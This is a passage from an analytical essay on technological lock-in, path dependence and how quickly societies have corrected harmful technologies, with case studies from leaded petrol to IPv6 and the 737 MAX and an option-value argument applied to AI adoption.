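Farrell and Saloner found that firms can stay with an old standard because they are unsure what other firms want. If all the firms know that they all prefer the new standard, and they decide in turn, they switch. The last firm will follow the others, so the one before it can safely move, and the same reasoning works back to the first. When firms are unsure of one another's preferences, several may be willing to follow a switch but none keen enough to start it. Talking can solve this problem for firms that want the same thing, but it can make the problem worse when their preferences differ, because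 a firm that prefers the old standard can discourage the rest by saying so.

In a 1986 article they showed that the opposite mistake is also possible, in which new users rush to a new technology and strand people who still depend on the old one. A large installed base therefore does not always prevent change, and the change may not be an improvement. When people are only waiting for each other to switch, a regulator can do a lot by setting a date on which everyone must switch, without paying anyone to accept a product they dislike.

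### How often the better design loses

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis dispute both the famous cases and the conclusion economists drew from them. Their earlier paper, *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), disputes the QWERTY case. It reports that Dvorak, who held a patent on the keyboard being tested, appeared to have directed the Navy's experiments himself. It also describes a trial that Earle Strong ran for the United States government in 1956. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further practice alongside ten QWERTY typists, and the QWERTY typists improved more.

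The trial was small, with ten typists in each group, and it provides little evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn. But it badly weakens the claim that retraining would pay for itself in ten days. If retraining costs an experienced typist more than she will ever gain, she and her employer are right to stay with QWERTY. David's history of how the keyboard spread could still be accurate, but he loses his best evidence that the result was a costly mistake.

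Liebowitz and Margolis then distinguish three claims people make when they call an outcome path dependent. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is someone who parts his hair on the left on a whim and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people make a reasonable choice with the knowledge they have, later discover that another would have been better, and find it costly to change. In third-degree path dependence, people take or keep the worse course even though somebody knows, or could find out, that a better one is available and worth its cost.

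Only the third degree involves a market error that someone could remedy, and they think it requires very restrictive conditions. Someone must know that the better design would pay but fail to profit from knowing it, while other buyers must know almost nothing beyond what the next purchase is worth to them.

Liebowitz and Margolis revisit one of Arthur's examples, in which the first buyer gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B's value rises faster with adoption. Buyers who consider only the present always choose A, even if B would be better for a large market. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that if each technology had an owner who expected 100 buyers, B's owner could spend up to 2,090 on attracting the early ones and still profit, while A's owner could spend only 1,450. B's owner could therefore outbid A's. In real markets, companies make this kind of investment through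 low introductory prices, advertising and patent licences.

Home video is their main historical example. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. JVC's rival format, VHS, used a larger cassette that held more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the United States in 1977, they could record for four hours, against two for Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling it. On this account, buyers abandoned an early leader for a product that suited them better, whereas people who tell the story as a case of lock-in usually say that Betamax was the better format and lost. The switch came when most households had yet to buy a recorder, so it does not show whether VHS could have won ten years later.

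Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan never found participants in laboratory markets stuck with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger was mostly "in the minds of theorists". The result suggests that people coordinate better than the simplest models assume. However, participants in an experiment have not spent years learning a skill or built a factory around one of the products, and David thought those investments had mattered most.

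Critics of Liebowitz and Margolis mostly defend the role of history, and less often try to show that QWERTY is a bad keyboard. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and computer searches to test several stories about the keyboard's origins, and found strong support for David and Arthur's view that particular historical circumstances shaped its development. That finding is compatible with Strong's trial, since a keyboard can owe its position to history and still not be worth replacing. David (2000) defines path dependence as a property of processes that cannot simply run backwards and whose outcome depends on chance events, so a process can be path dependent whether or not it ends badly.

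Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, extends the argument to entire energy systems. He argues that industrial economies are locked into fossil fuels because the technologies and the institutions that govern them developed together and strengthened each other. Energy is a harder case for Liebowitz and Margolis than video recorders because nobody owns the alternative to a whole energy system, whereas Sony and JVC each owned a format and could spend money to promote it. Suppliers of cleaner energy also cannot charge for much of its benefit, because that benefit goes to people who are not their customers.

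Even if third-degree cases are rare, second-degree cases still matter for safety because they are the Collingridge dilemma in economic terms. Liebowitz and Margolis do not call them inefficient, because nobody could have chosen better at the time. That is a fair judgment of the people who made the choice, but it does not make the later correction any cheaper. A society that expects to discover some harms late therefore has a reason to slow adoption while it looks for them. Liebowitz and Margolis give good grounds for doubting that markets often ignore a better product that is ready and worth its cost, but much weaker grounds for thinking that early adoption leaves the cost of correction unchanged.

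### Correcting the leader instead of replacing it

Arthur's model is about switching to a rival technology. Arthur assumes that the version each person buys is "frozen in design" at purchase, so owners don't benefit from later improvements. This is roughly true of a typewriter or a reactor, although an owner can sometimes pay to modify one. It is not true of a product that its maker can change after selling it.

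In the earlier example, if A leads by 200 and B's maker finds a safety improvement worth 3 to each user, buyers still choose A and the improvement fails. If A's maker finds it instead, the next buyer gets it by choosing A, as she would have anyway. If A's maker can also send it to 1,000 existing users, it is immediately worth 3,000 to them in total. None of them has to wait for others to switch or give up the benefits of a popular design. A's large lead then helps the correction, because one company can reach nearly everybody.

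The typewriter industry corrected a serious fault in its product while QWERTY was taking over. On early machines, typists could not see what they were printing. By the mid-1890s the American industry was moving rapidly to machines whose typebars struck the front of the paper, in plain view. These machines kept the QWERTY keyboard, so typists could use their existing skill on a better machine. Makers could change almost everything behind the keys, but not the keyboard layout that typists had memorised.

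How hard a technology is to correct depends less on how many people use it than on what they have to do or change. A company can repair a hidden fault in a popular product without asking its users to do anything. If the repair changes something that users have learned or built on, they may resist it even when it comes from the company they already buy from, as some users of hosted chatbots have done. Internet protocols, the shared rules computers use to exchange data, are harder to correct than a single company's product because many independent organisations have to act. Habits can also outlast the fault that made them risky. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's argument to people who hand work over to AI, and suggests that choices which suit each person can add up to lower shared standards of knowledge.

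A leading company may also have little commercial reason to correct its product. With A ahead by 200, a rival would need an improvement worth more than 16 to win back a single S-type buyer, which is more than B was originally worth to her. A's maker could therefore leave a fairly serious fault alone and lose hardly any sales. It can correct the product for everyone, but its customers cannot put much pressure on it by threatening to leave, so the pressure may have to come from a regulator or a court.

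## How long corrections took in technologies already in wide use

Corrections are complete for four of the six technologies in the table below and still under way for the other two. The quickest took about two years from the first serious public warning, and the slowest took almost a century. Wide adoption explains only part of the difference. One long delay began when the product had been on sale for just two years, while another product changed quickly even though airlines around the world relied on it.

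| Technology | First serious warning | Decision to correct | Correction largely complete | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925, at a hearing in the United States | 1970s, when phase-outs began | 2021, when the last country stopped selling it for road use | Organised interests, disputed science, and later the cars and refineries that used it |
| CFCs | 1974, in a scientific paper | 1987, in the Montreal Protocol | 1996 in richer countries, 2010 elsewhere | Slow knowledge, producers' opposition, uses with no ready substitute |
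| American railway couplers and brakes | 1871, in a Senate resolution | 1893, in the Safety Appliance Act | 1900, with stricter brake rules up to 1910 | Railways' opposition, incompatible equipment, extended deadlines |
| Rear cameras in American cars | 2008 at the latest, when Congress ordered a rule | 2014 | 2039 (forecast) | Slow rule-making, then old cars still in use |
| Internet addresses (IPv6) | 1990 | Mid-1990s, in a new standard | About 2045, if the trend continues | Coordination among many networks, little gain for each |
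| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018, in the first crash | March 2019 | November 2020, for the flight-control software | Older rules for an amended design, reluctance to ground the fleet |

Anyone who counted private doubts inside companies would choose earlier warnings for some of these cases.

### Leaded petrol

Chemists at General Motors found in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead improved engine performance, according to Chemistry World, and leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. Few drivers therefore depended on it when experts warned about its health effects at a 1925 hearing. The manufacturer suspended sales during a government inquiry and resumed them in 1926, after the investigating committee found no good grounds for a ban.

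Leaded petrol is not a simple example of lock-in, because in 1925 stopping sales was cheap enough that the seller did it for about a year. The obstacles to stopping permanently were the lack of proof that small doses harmed the public and the large amount of money the companies selling the fuel stood to lose. The United Nations Environment Programme quotes one of its officials calling leaded petrol a huge mistake "even if people may not have known it at the time", though some people had at least strongly suspected it.

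By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead, and the many cars that used it had become an obstacle to removing the lead. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the converters, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol for the new cars. They kept selling leaded petrol for older cars, which meant it could be phased out as those cars were replaced, and no owner had to scrap one early.

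Poorer countries were the last to stop using leaded petrol. Less than twenty years before the last country stopped, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). By then the science was no longer in serious doubt, and other countries had run their cars on unleaded petrol for years. But each government still had to decide to switch, and its refiners or importers had to change what they supplied. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes a 19-year campaign by UNEP and its partners, which ended when Algerian service stations stopped selling the fuel in July 2021.

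### CFCs

Manufacturers began using gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s, and later in spray cans and foams. The gases seemed safe because they do not burn and are not very poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

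For the four decades before 1974, the fault in CFC refrigerants went uncorrected because nobody knew about it. Testing refrigerators would not have revealed the fault, which came from the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. A slower launch would have helped only if somebody had used the time to study that chemistry.

The thirteen years between the paper and the Montreal Protocol are harder to classify. Producers disputed the theory, and nobody reported the severe ozone loss over Antarctica until 1985. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 because other propellants worked well enough, but the CFCs used in refrigeration were harder to replace. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production by fixed dates, and later amendments required a phase-out.

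A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could also sell the substitutes, so the correction reached production fairly quickly. But households kept their old refrigerators until they wore out, and the gases already released stay in the atmosphere for decades.

### Railway couplers and brakes

In the 1870s, American railway workers joined freight cars by standing between them, guiding a metal link into a slot and dropping in a pin. Brakemen stopped the train by climbing on top of the moving cars and working the brakes by hand. McDonald (1993) writes in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had left. In an 1871 resolution, Senator Charles Sumner called for an investigation into how to reduce railway deaths.

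American railways were slow to put air brakes on freight trains partly because they had to wait for a version that worked on long ones. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, and by 1880 railways had fitted his automatic version to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. But he did not adapt it to long freight trains until about 1887, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. Railways began to install the new brakes and automatic couplers after 1888, partly because the equipment also raised productivity.

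Cost and the difficulty of coordination slowed safety improvements on US railways. Railways mostly opposed safety laws, and a worker's death cost them perhaps $200 before Congress tightened employers' liability in 1908. They also ran one another's cars, so an automatic coupler was of limited use until the next car had a compatible one. Conflicting state laws added to the problem. Yet railways could evidently coordinate when it paid them to. Those across most of the country had achieved a uniform track gauge by 1886, a year before Congress created the first federal commerce regulator, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*. A company that changed its gauge could exchange traffic with its neighbours, whereas much of the benefit of a safer coupler went to its workers.

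The U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* set a deadline of 1 January 1898 but let the Interstate Commerce Commission grant extensions. Railways asked for them, and the Commission postponed full enforcement until August 1900.

McDonald's casualty figures allow a rough estimate of the harm caused by postponement. In 1899, coupling and uncoupling killed 180 of about 179,000 trainmen and injured 5,055. In 1901, it killed 163 of about 209,000 and injured 2,377. At the 1901 rates, there would have been about 40 fewer deaths and 3,000 fewer injuries in 1899.

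The Act does not explain the whole improvement. Coupling injuries fell by more than a third between 1893 and 1894, long before the deadline. Railways were already installing the equipment by then, and they also employed fewer trainmen. Deaths rose again for several years after 1902, possibly because reporting improved. Still, the fall in annual injuries from about 49 per thousand trainmen in 1893 to 11 in 1908 is too large to dismiss.

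### Waiting for old cars to leave the road

Rear cameras show how long a correction can take when nobody has to be persuaded to switch. In 2008, Congress told regulators to write a rule on rear visibility because drivers were reversing over small children they could not see. Regulators finished the rule in 2014, and every new car had to comply from May 2018. The rule exempted cars already on the road, a practice called grandfathering.

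The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body that American insurers fund, forecasts how quickly vehicle safety features spread. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, reported an estimate that 95 per cent of registered vehicles would have rear cameras in 2039, 21 years after the rule requiring them in new vehicles took full effect. The estimate was 2045 for automatic emergency braking and after 2050 for headlights that turn with the steering.

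New safety features spread slowly because owners replace only a small share of cars each year. Suppose every new car has a feature, and buyers replace one car in sixteen each year. If they always scrap the oldest cars, the feature reaches 95 per cent of the fleet in about 15 years. If they scrap cars regardless of age, it takes about 46. The real figure lies between the two, and a feature that starts as an expensive option takes longer. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) notes that collision-avoidance systems first appeared on a small number of luxury vehicles, so they initially had little effect on the total number of crashes.

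The cars already on the road delay the benefit of a redesign but don't prevent the redesign itself. A regulator can shorten the delay by requiring a safety feature in new cars sooner, but the rest of the delay depends on how long people keep their old cars. Requiring owners to retrofit old cars would be faster, though for a small device it may cost more than most owners think it is worth.

### IPv6

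Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs a numerical address. The older addressing system, IPv4, has room for about 4.3 billion. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, dates recognition of the coming shortage to 1990 (*How We Measure*, 2025). The internet was still tiny then, but it was doubling in size every year, and one important group of addresses was on course to run out in 1994.

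In the mid-1990s, engineers published IPv6, a replacement for IPv4 with far more addresses than anyone is likely to need. But a device with only an IPv6 address cannot talk directly to one with only an IPv4 address, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep running IPv4 too. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) explains that paying for the second system does not lower a network's costs or increase its revenue or market share. Some operators therefore see little reason to hurry.

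Workarounds also kept the internet growing, which removed much of the pressure for a permanent correction. Engineers first stopped handing out addresses in blocks of a few fixed sizes, a practice that had wasted many of them, and later let whole households and offices share one address.

Huston recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* (2025) that in the early 1990s nobody could conceive of the transition taking more than five years. He now projects from the current trend that it will end in 2045. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports that half of Google's users now reach it over IPv6. SIDN's *IPv6 capability now past 50 per cent in APAC region as well* (2025) gives regional shares of 52 per cent for North America, 28 per cent for the region that includes Europe and 4 per cent for Africa. SIDN puts worldwide growth at a little under five percentage points a year. At that rate the transition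 would finish in the late 2030s, though the networks with the least reason to move may well be the last to do so.

Of the six cases, IPv6 gives the clearest support for lock-in. Engineers have known for over thirty years that IPv4 has too few addresses, and a working replacement exists. The main obstacle is that too few networks gain by switching first. But the shortage mostly causes expense and inconvenience, and people might have coordinated sooner if it had been causing deaths.

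### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 8 March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first 737 MAX by amending an existing certificate. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020) describes the aircraft as the twelfth derivative of a design first certified in 1967. An amended certificate lets a manufacturer follow older rules for many parts that it has not significantly changed. This is another form of grandfathering, one that lawmakers have also used for AI systems. It can be sensible, because retesting a proven part achieves little, but it also helped a new airliner enter service without a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults to pilots in order of urgency. *Flying* reports that the FAA accepted Boeing's arguments against installing one.

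Boeing added new software, called MCAS, to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA and Boeing let the fleet keep flying, and the advice to pilots did not mention MCAS by name. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 more. Authorities then grounded the aircraft, Boeing rewrote the software, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

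Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) quotes the House committee's Democratic majority, which blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and very poor oversight by the FAA. Earlier adoption also mattered, because airlines that already owned many 737s and employed pilots who knew how to fly them wanted a new model that needed little retraining, much as typewriter buyers wanted QWERTY. This gave Boeing a strong reason to modify the old design, and MCAS was one of the changes that helped the new aircraft handle like its predecessor.

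The 737's popularity thus helped create the fault but did not stop Boeing from repairing it. Replacing the older parts of the design has been harder. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system, starting two years later. Two more MAX models were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety changes.

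### What made some corrections fast

One of the quickest corrections involved bacon. Producers have cured meat with nitrites for centuries, partly because nitrites prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can react with other food in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. The United States did not ban nitrites, because no single known preservative could do everything they did. Instead, in 1978 the Department of Agriculture required bacon producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. It monitored the plants and gave technical help to those that struggled to comply. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) reports that within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable levels of the harmful chemicals.

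Centuries of use did not greatly hinder the correction to bacon, because consumers did not have to do anything. A limited number of plants had to change one step in their process, using an ingredient they could already buy. Similarly, one company could write the repair to the MAX software for every aircraft. CFC production was also concentrated in a few companies, but refrigerator makers needed time to redesign their products around the substitutes.

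Binding deadlines help most when they are hard to postpone and the people they bind can comply. The railways had a deadline but obtained a delay of more than two and a half years. European governments gave themselves seven years to phase out leaded petrol, when unleaded fuel was already on sale. Economists recommend a common deadline when everyone is waiting for everyone else to switch, but one would be difficult to set for IPv6 because no regulator has authority over all the world's networks.

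A firm deadline and an available substitute often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each affects the speed of a correction. Governments may be willing to set a deadline because a substitute exists, and companies may develop a substitute because they expect a deadline. Both happened to some extent with CFCs.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Famous cases are a poor sample of technologies in general. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections, and most of its cases are "false negatives", meaning hazards that authorities failed to prevent despite warnings. The preface to the first volume, quoted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, concludes that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of information. That may be true, but a collection of hazards with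 early warnings will contain few cases in which nobody had any information, so it may understate the importance of ignorance.

The agency's editors knew they had left out false alarms. For the first volume, in 2001, they invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched more thoroughly for the 2013 volume. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

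One review examined 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from books by critics of regulation. It classified 28 as real risks and 32 as still undecided. In 11 cases no regulator had acted, in seven the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and six involved a trade-off between risks. The remaining four were classified as false alarms: a mass vaccination against swine flu, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected.

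The review gives good reason to distrust lists of supposed scares, since the 88 include acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. But the review does not show how often precaution is mistaken. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner thought settled, real risks outnumber false alarms by 28 to four. If all 32 undecided risks turned out not to exist, and regulators had acted on each of them, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28.

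The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism reduced the number of British parents who had their children vaccinated, but no regulator restricted the vaccine, so the case does not count. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network criticises the definition for requiring both regulatory action and high scientific confidence that the risk is low.

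Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". Their evidence cannot support that comparison, because the agency handpicked its false negatives and critics of regulation supplied the false alarms. A fair comparison would start from a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known, and would include products that caution kept off the market.

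They also suggest that people can quickly notice and reverse excessive regulation. For example, the United States suspended swine flu vaccination within months, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine and some had developed a rare nerve disease. But a precaution can also be hard to undo once people have become used to it, as happened with food irradiation. Regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after worrying animal studies and approved no new uses until the 1980s. By then many shoppers distrusted the process, and it never became common.

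### Corrections delayed and corrections prevented

Wide adoption did not completely prevent correction in any of the six cases. However, six well-known cases cannot show how often it does. People tend to write histories of faults that were eventually fixed, and they may not recognize a fault that everyone has come to accept. IPv6 could also stall before it replaces IPv4, and the aircraft that Congress exempted may fly for decades without the alerting system that newer designs must have.

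These cases are better evidence about whether corrections are delayed than about whether they are prevented. IPv6 and the car fleet show that an installed base can slow a correction by decades even when hardly anyone opposes the change. Leaded petrol shows that a correction can take just as long for other reasons, since the early decisions to keep selling the fuel came before most drivers depended on it. With CFCs, the longest part of the delay came before anyone discovered the harm.

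The length of a delay is a poor guide to the harm it does. UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. UNEP led the campaign and has an interest in a large figure, but even a tenth of it would mean more than 120,000 deaths for each year of delay. Coupling accidents killed 1,534 American trainmen and injured more than 45,000 from 1893 to 1900, while railways changed their equipment. The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying for only five months after its first crash, until a second crash killed 157 people. The move to IPv6 has taken about thirty years so far, and the harm has been mostly financial.

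## The case for keeping early decisions reversible

Collingridge thought people would always make mistakes about new technologies, so he did not expect better forecasting to solve his dilemma. He advised people to choose technologies that would let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with this advice.

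### Choosing technologies that are cheap to change

Collingridge preferred the option with low fixed costs when nobody could estimate in advance what correcting a decision would cost, because people lose less if they have to abandon it. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and that the mistake costs them little more than the correct choice would have.

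Many small units leave more choices open than a few large ones. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. If a plant takes ten years to build, its owner learns nothing from operating it until most of the money has been spent.

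He also wanted society to keep several technologies in use. In Arthur's model, an improved rival can still win customers back if the leader is not too far ahead. A government that avoids subsidising a favourite therefore leaves more time for a correction to come from a rival technology.

Collingridge thought that people should keep examining a technology even after it has become entrenched, and that they should not leave the job to a few experts. Leaded petrol shows why. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and the safe exposure limit based on his findings turned out to be wrong.

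### Starting with strict rules and relaxing them

Some hazards are too dangerous to learn about by trial and error. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States had dealt with five such hazards. They recommend that regulators first protect against the worst outcome, err on the side of caution while the danger is uncertain, and use tests to learn about the danger instead of waiting for an accident. Regulators can then relax the limits if the evidence is reassuring.

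Their clearest example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg cancelled an experiment because colleagues feared that altered bacteria might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they voluntarily complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to continue that moratorium and follow safety guidelines in all other experiments.

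The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funded the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. It banned six types of experiment, including any that used more than ten litres of culture or deliberately released altered organisms into the environment. For the more dangerous of the remaining experiments, it required secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, so that if something went wrong, the damage would probably stay in the building.

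Researchers then tested whether the danger was real. Volunteers swallowed as many as ten billion of the usual laboratory bacteria, all of which died within a few days. In a worst-case experiment, scientists put the DNA of a virus into bacteria and gave them to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and much less often than the virus itself did. Critics replied that even this one result showed a new route of infection. The NIH relaxed its guidelines four times between 1978 and 1982, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any type of experiment.

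Some critics suspected that scientists had played down their disagreements once they feared outside control. The NIH was also regulating research it funded. Morone and Woodhouse find the accusation of bias unpersuasive and point out that no known health problems followed. But that could be because the guidelines prevented an accident or because there was never much danger.

The NIH also had an easier task than most regulators. It could contain the hazard and test it in a laboratory, whereas a realistic test of the worst nuclear accident would mean letting a large reactor melt down. It was regulating experiments, before many businesses or customers depended on the results. Relaxing a rule gave researchers something they wanted, but a regulator who starts with loose rules and discovers a danger later has to restrict what people have already invested in.

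### What it is worth to wait

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that keeping a decision open can be valuable in itself. For example, preserving wild land leaves the option of developing it later, whereas development cannot be undone. Option value is the gain from keeping a decision open until more is known. The OECD calls it quasi-option value and says it depends on uncertainty, an irreversible action and an opportunity to learn.

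An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for reversibility depends on the details. Suppose a new product earns society 10 in the first period. In the second period, it either earns another 10, with probability 0.8, or causes a loss of 60, with probability 0.2. Any release in the first period, even a small trial, reveals which outcome will occur before the second period begins.

| Choice | First period | Second period, if safe | Second period, if harmful | Expected value |
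|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release that nobody can undo | 10 | 10 | −60 | 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges anyway | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Wait, but only release reveals the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release that society can withdraw for 5 | 10 | 10 | −5 | 10 + 8 − 1 = 17 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale that nobody can undo, expanded only if safe | 1 | 10 | −6 | 1 + 8 − 1.2 = 7.8 |

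If society can learn whether the product is safe without releasing it, waiting is worth 8, because society then releases the product only if it is safe. If waiting reveals nothing, release in the second period would lose 4 on average (8 minus 12), so society does better never to release the product, and waiting is worth 0.

A planner who forgets that news is coming would value waiting at 0 and release at 6, and so would release the product. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe option value as the tax on irreversible action that would correct this mistake. Here the tax is 8, the difference between the value of waiting when the planner accounts for the news and the value when the planner forgets it. The tax reduces the value of release from 6 to −2.

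But option value does not always justify delay. If release earned 15 in the first period instead of 10, it would be worth 11 even if it were irreversible, and society should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher themselves said that an action should not be ruled out just because it is irreversible.

The best choice in the example depends on whether society can undo the release and whether it can learn if the product is harmful without releasing it. If society can easily withdraw the product, it should release it at full scale, because it will collect the early gains and avoid nearly all the later loss. If it cannot, it should wait when research or time will reveal the harm, and run a small trial when only use will reveal it. For example, a developer cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight AI model that people have already downloaded.

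### When only use can reveal the harm

Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for delay weakens when people can learn about a project only by starting it. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the seabed holds enough oil to be worth extracting. But they think this is unusual for environmental harm, which scientists can often study without starting the project. Biologists don't have to cut down a forest to investigate whether its plants have medical uses.

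Economists who write about AI disagree partly because they make different assumptions about learning. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that the case for faster adoption is generally stronger if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, and stronger still if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market.

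Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) finds that if society can learn about the risks over time, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that if AI proves riskier than expected, changing course is easier before many industries depend on it.

Even if Gans is right about how regulators learn, that does not mean everyone should adopt a product at once. If the possible loss in the example were 100 instead of 60, an irreversible full release would be worth −2, while the one-tenth trial would still be worth 7. The trial gives up most of the first period's earnings but keeps all of the second's if the product is safe. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments of this kind rather than a pause in development. OpenAI had tried a related approach in 2019, when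 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

How small a trial can be depends on how much use it takes to learn something. Fisher and Hanemann note that the simplest models assume that any development, however small, reveals everything. In practice, a project may need to reach some minimum size before anyone learns much, and the best size may be well above that.

### Harms that a small trial misses

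A small trial can be misleading if the harm appears only when many people use the product. For example, a school that gives a chatbot to one class can find out whether those pupils write worse essays, but not what employers will think of exam grades once every pupil in the country has a chatbot.

If the trial in the example detects the harm only half the time, there is a one-in-ten chance that society will expand a harmful product because the trial made it look safe. The trial is then worth only 2.4 (1 + 8 − 0.6 − 6), less than the 6 from releasing the product to everyone at the start, because society gives up most of the early earnings and still risks the full loss.

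The harm from CFCs would have been very hard to judge from a small trial. Morone and Woodhouse report that ozone levels can vary by as much as 25 per cent from day to day, so most scientists doubted that direct measurements could confirm the damage until about 5 per cent of the ozone had gone. Using a tenth as much of the gases would have done less harm, but the damage would have been even harder to detect.

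Scientists tested the theory without waiting for a measurable loss of ozone. They confirmed in the laboratory that ultraviolet light releases chlorine from CFCs, and they used weather balloons to find that the gases were breaking down in the stratosphere at about the predicted rate. The balloon test was possible only after people had released CFCs, but anyone who had thought of the question and had a suitable ultraviolet lamp could have done the laboratory test before the first CFC refrigerator went on sale.

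### Paying for flexibility

Flexible technologies often cost more to run. Genus and Stirling describe a trade-off between flexibility and economies of scale, since one very large power station may produce cheaper electricity than many small ones if nothing goes wrong. Maintaining several designs also means losing some of the advantages that a single design would gain from having more users.

In the example, being able to withdraw the product raises the value of release from 6 to 17, so that ability is worth 11 to society. If the maker would bear only 10 of the 60 in losses, a release that nobody can undo is worth 16 to it, and one that it can withdraw for 5 is worth 17. The maker would therefore pay at most 1 for the ability to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it does. If makers are left to decide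 how reversible their products should be, they will probably provide too little reversibility.

Small steps can also be too slow. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that climate change is a problem for Collingridge's approach, because it seems to demand large and urgent changes. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a radical one, but concede that the tension remains. A country locked into fossil fuels may have to build a lot of new infrastructure before it knows which design is best.

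### Whether anyone will use the power to withdraw

A plan to withdraw a harmful product works only if someone carries it out once people profit from the product or depend on it. American railways knew the deadline for fitting safer couplers years in advance and still obtained an extension.

In the example, release is still better than waiting if there is only an even chance that anyone will withdraw the product after bad news, because it is worth 11.5. But if the possible loss were 600 instead of 60, release would be worth only 5.1 even with a 90 per cent chance of withdrawal, compared with 8 for waiting until the truth emerged. People who rely on withdrawal to prevent a very large loss need to be almost certain that it will happen. The warning must also come before the harm starts, because withdrawing a drug does not help people it has already injured.

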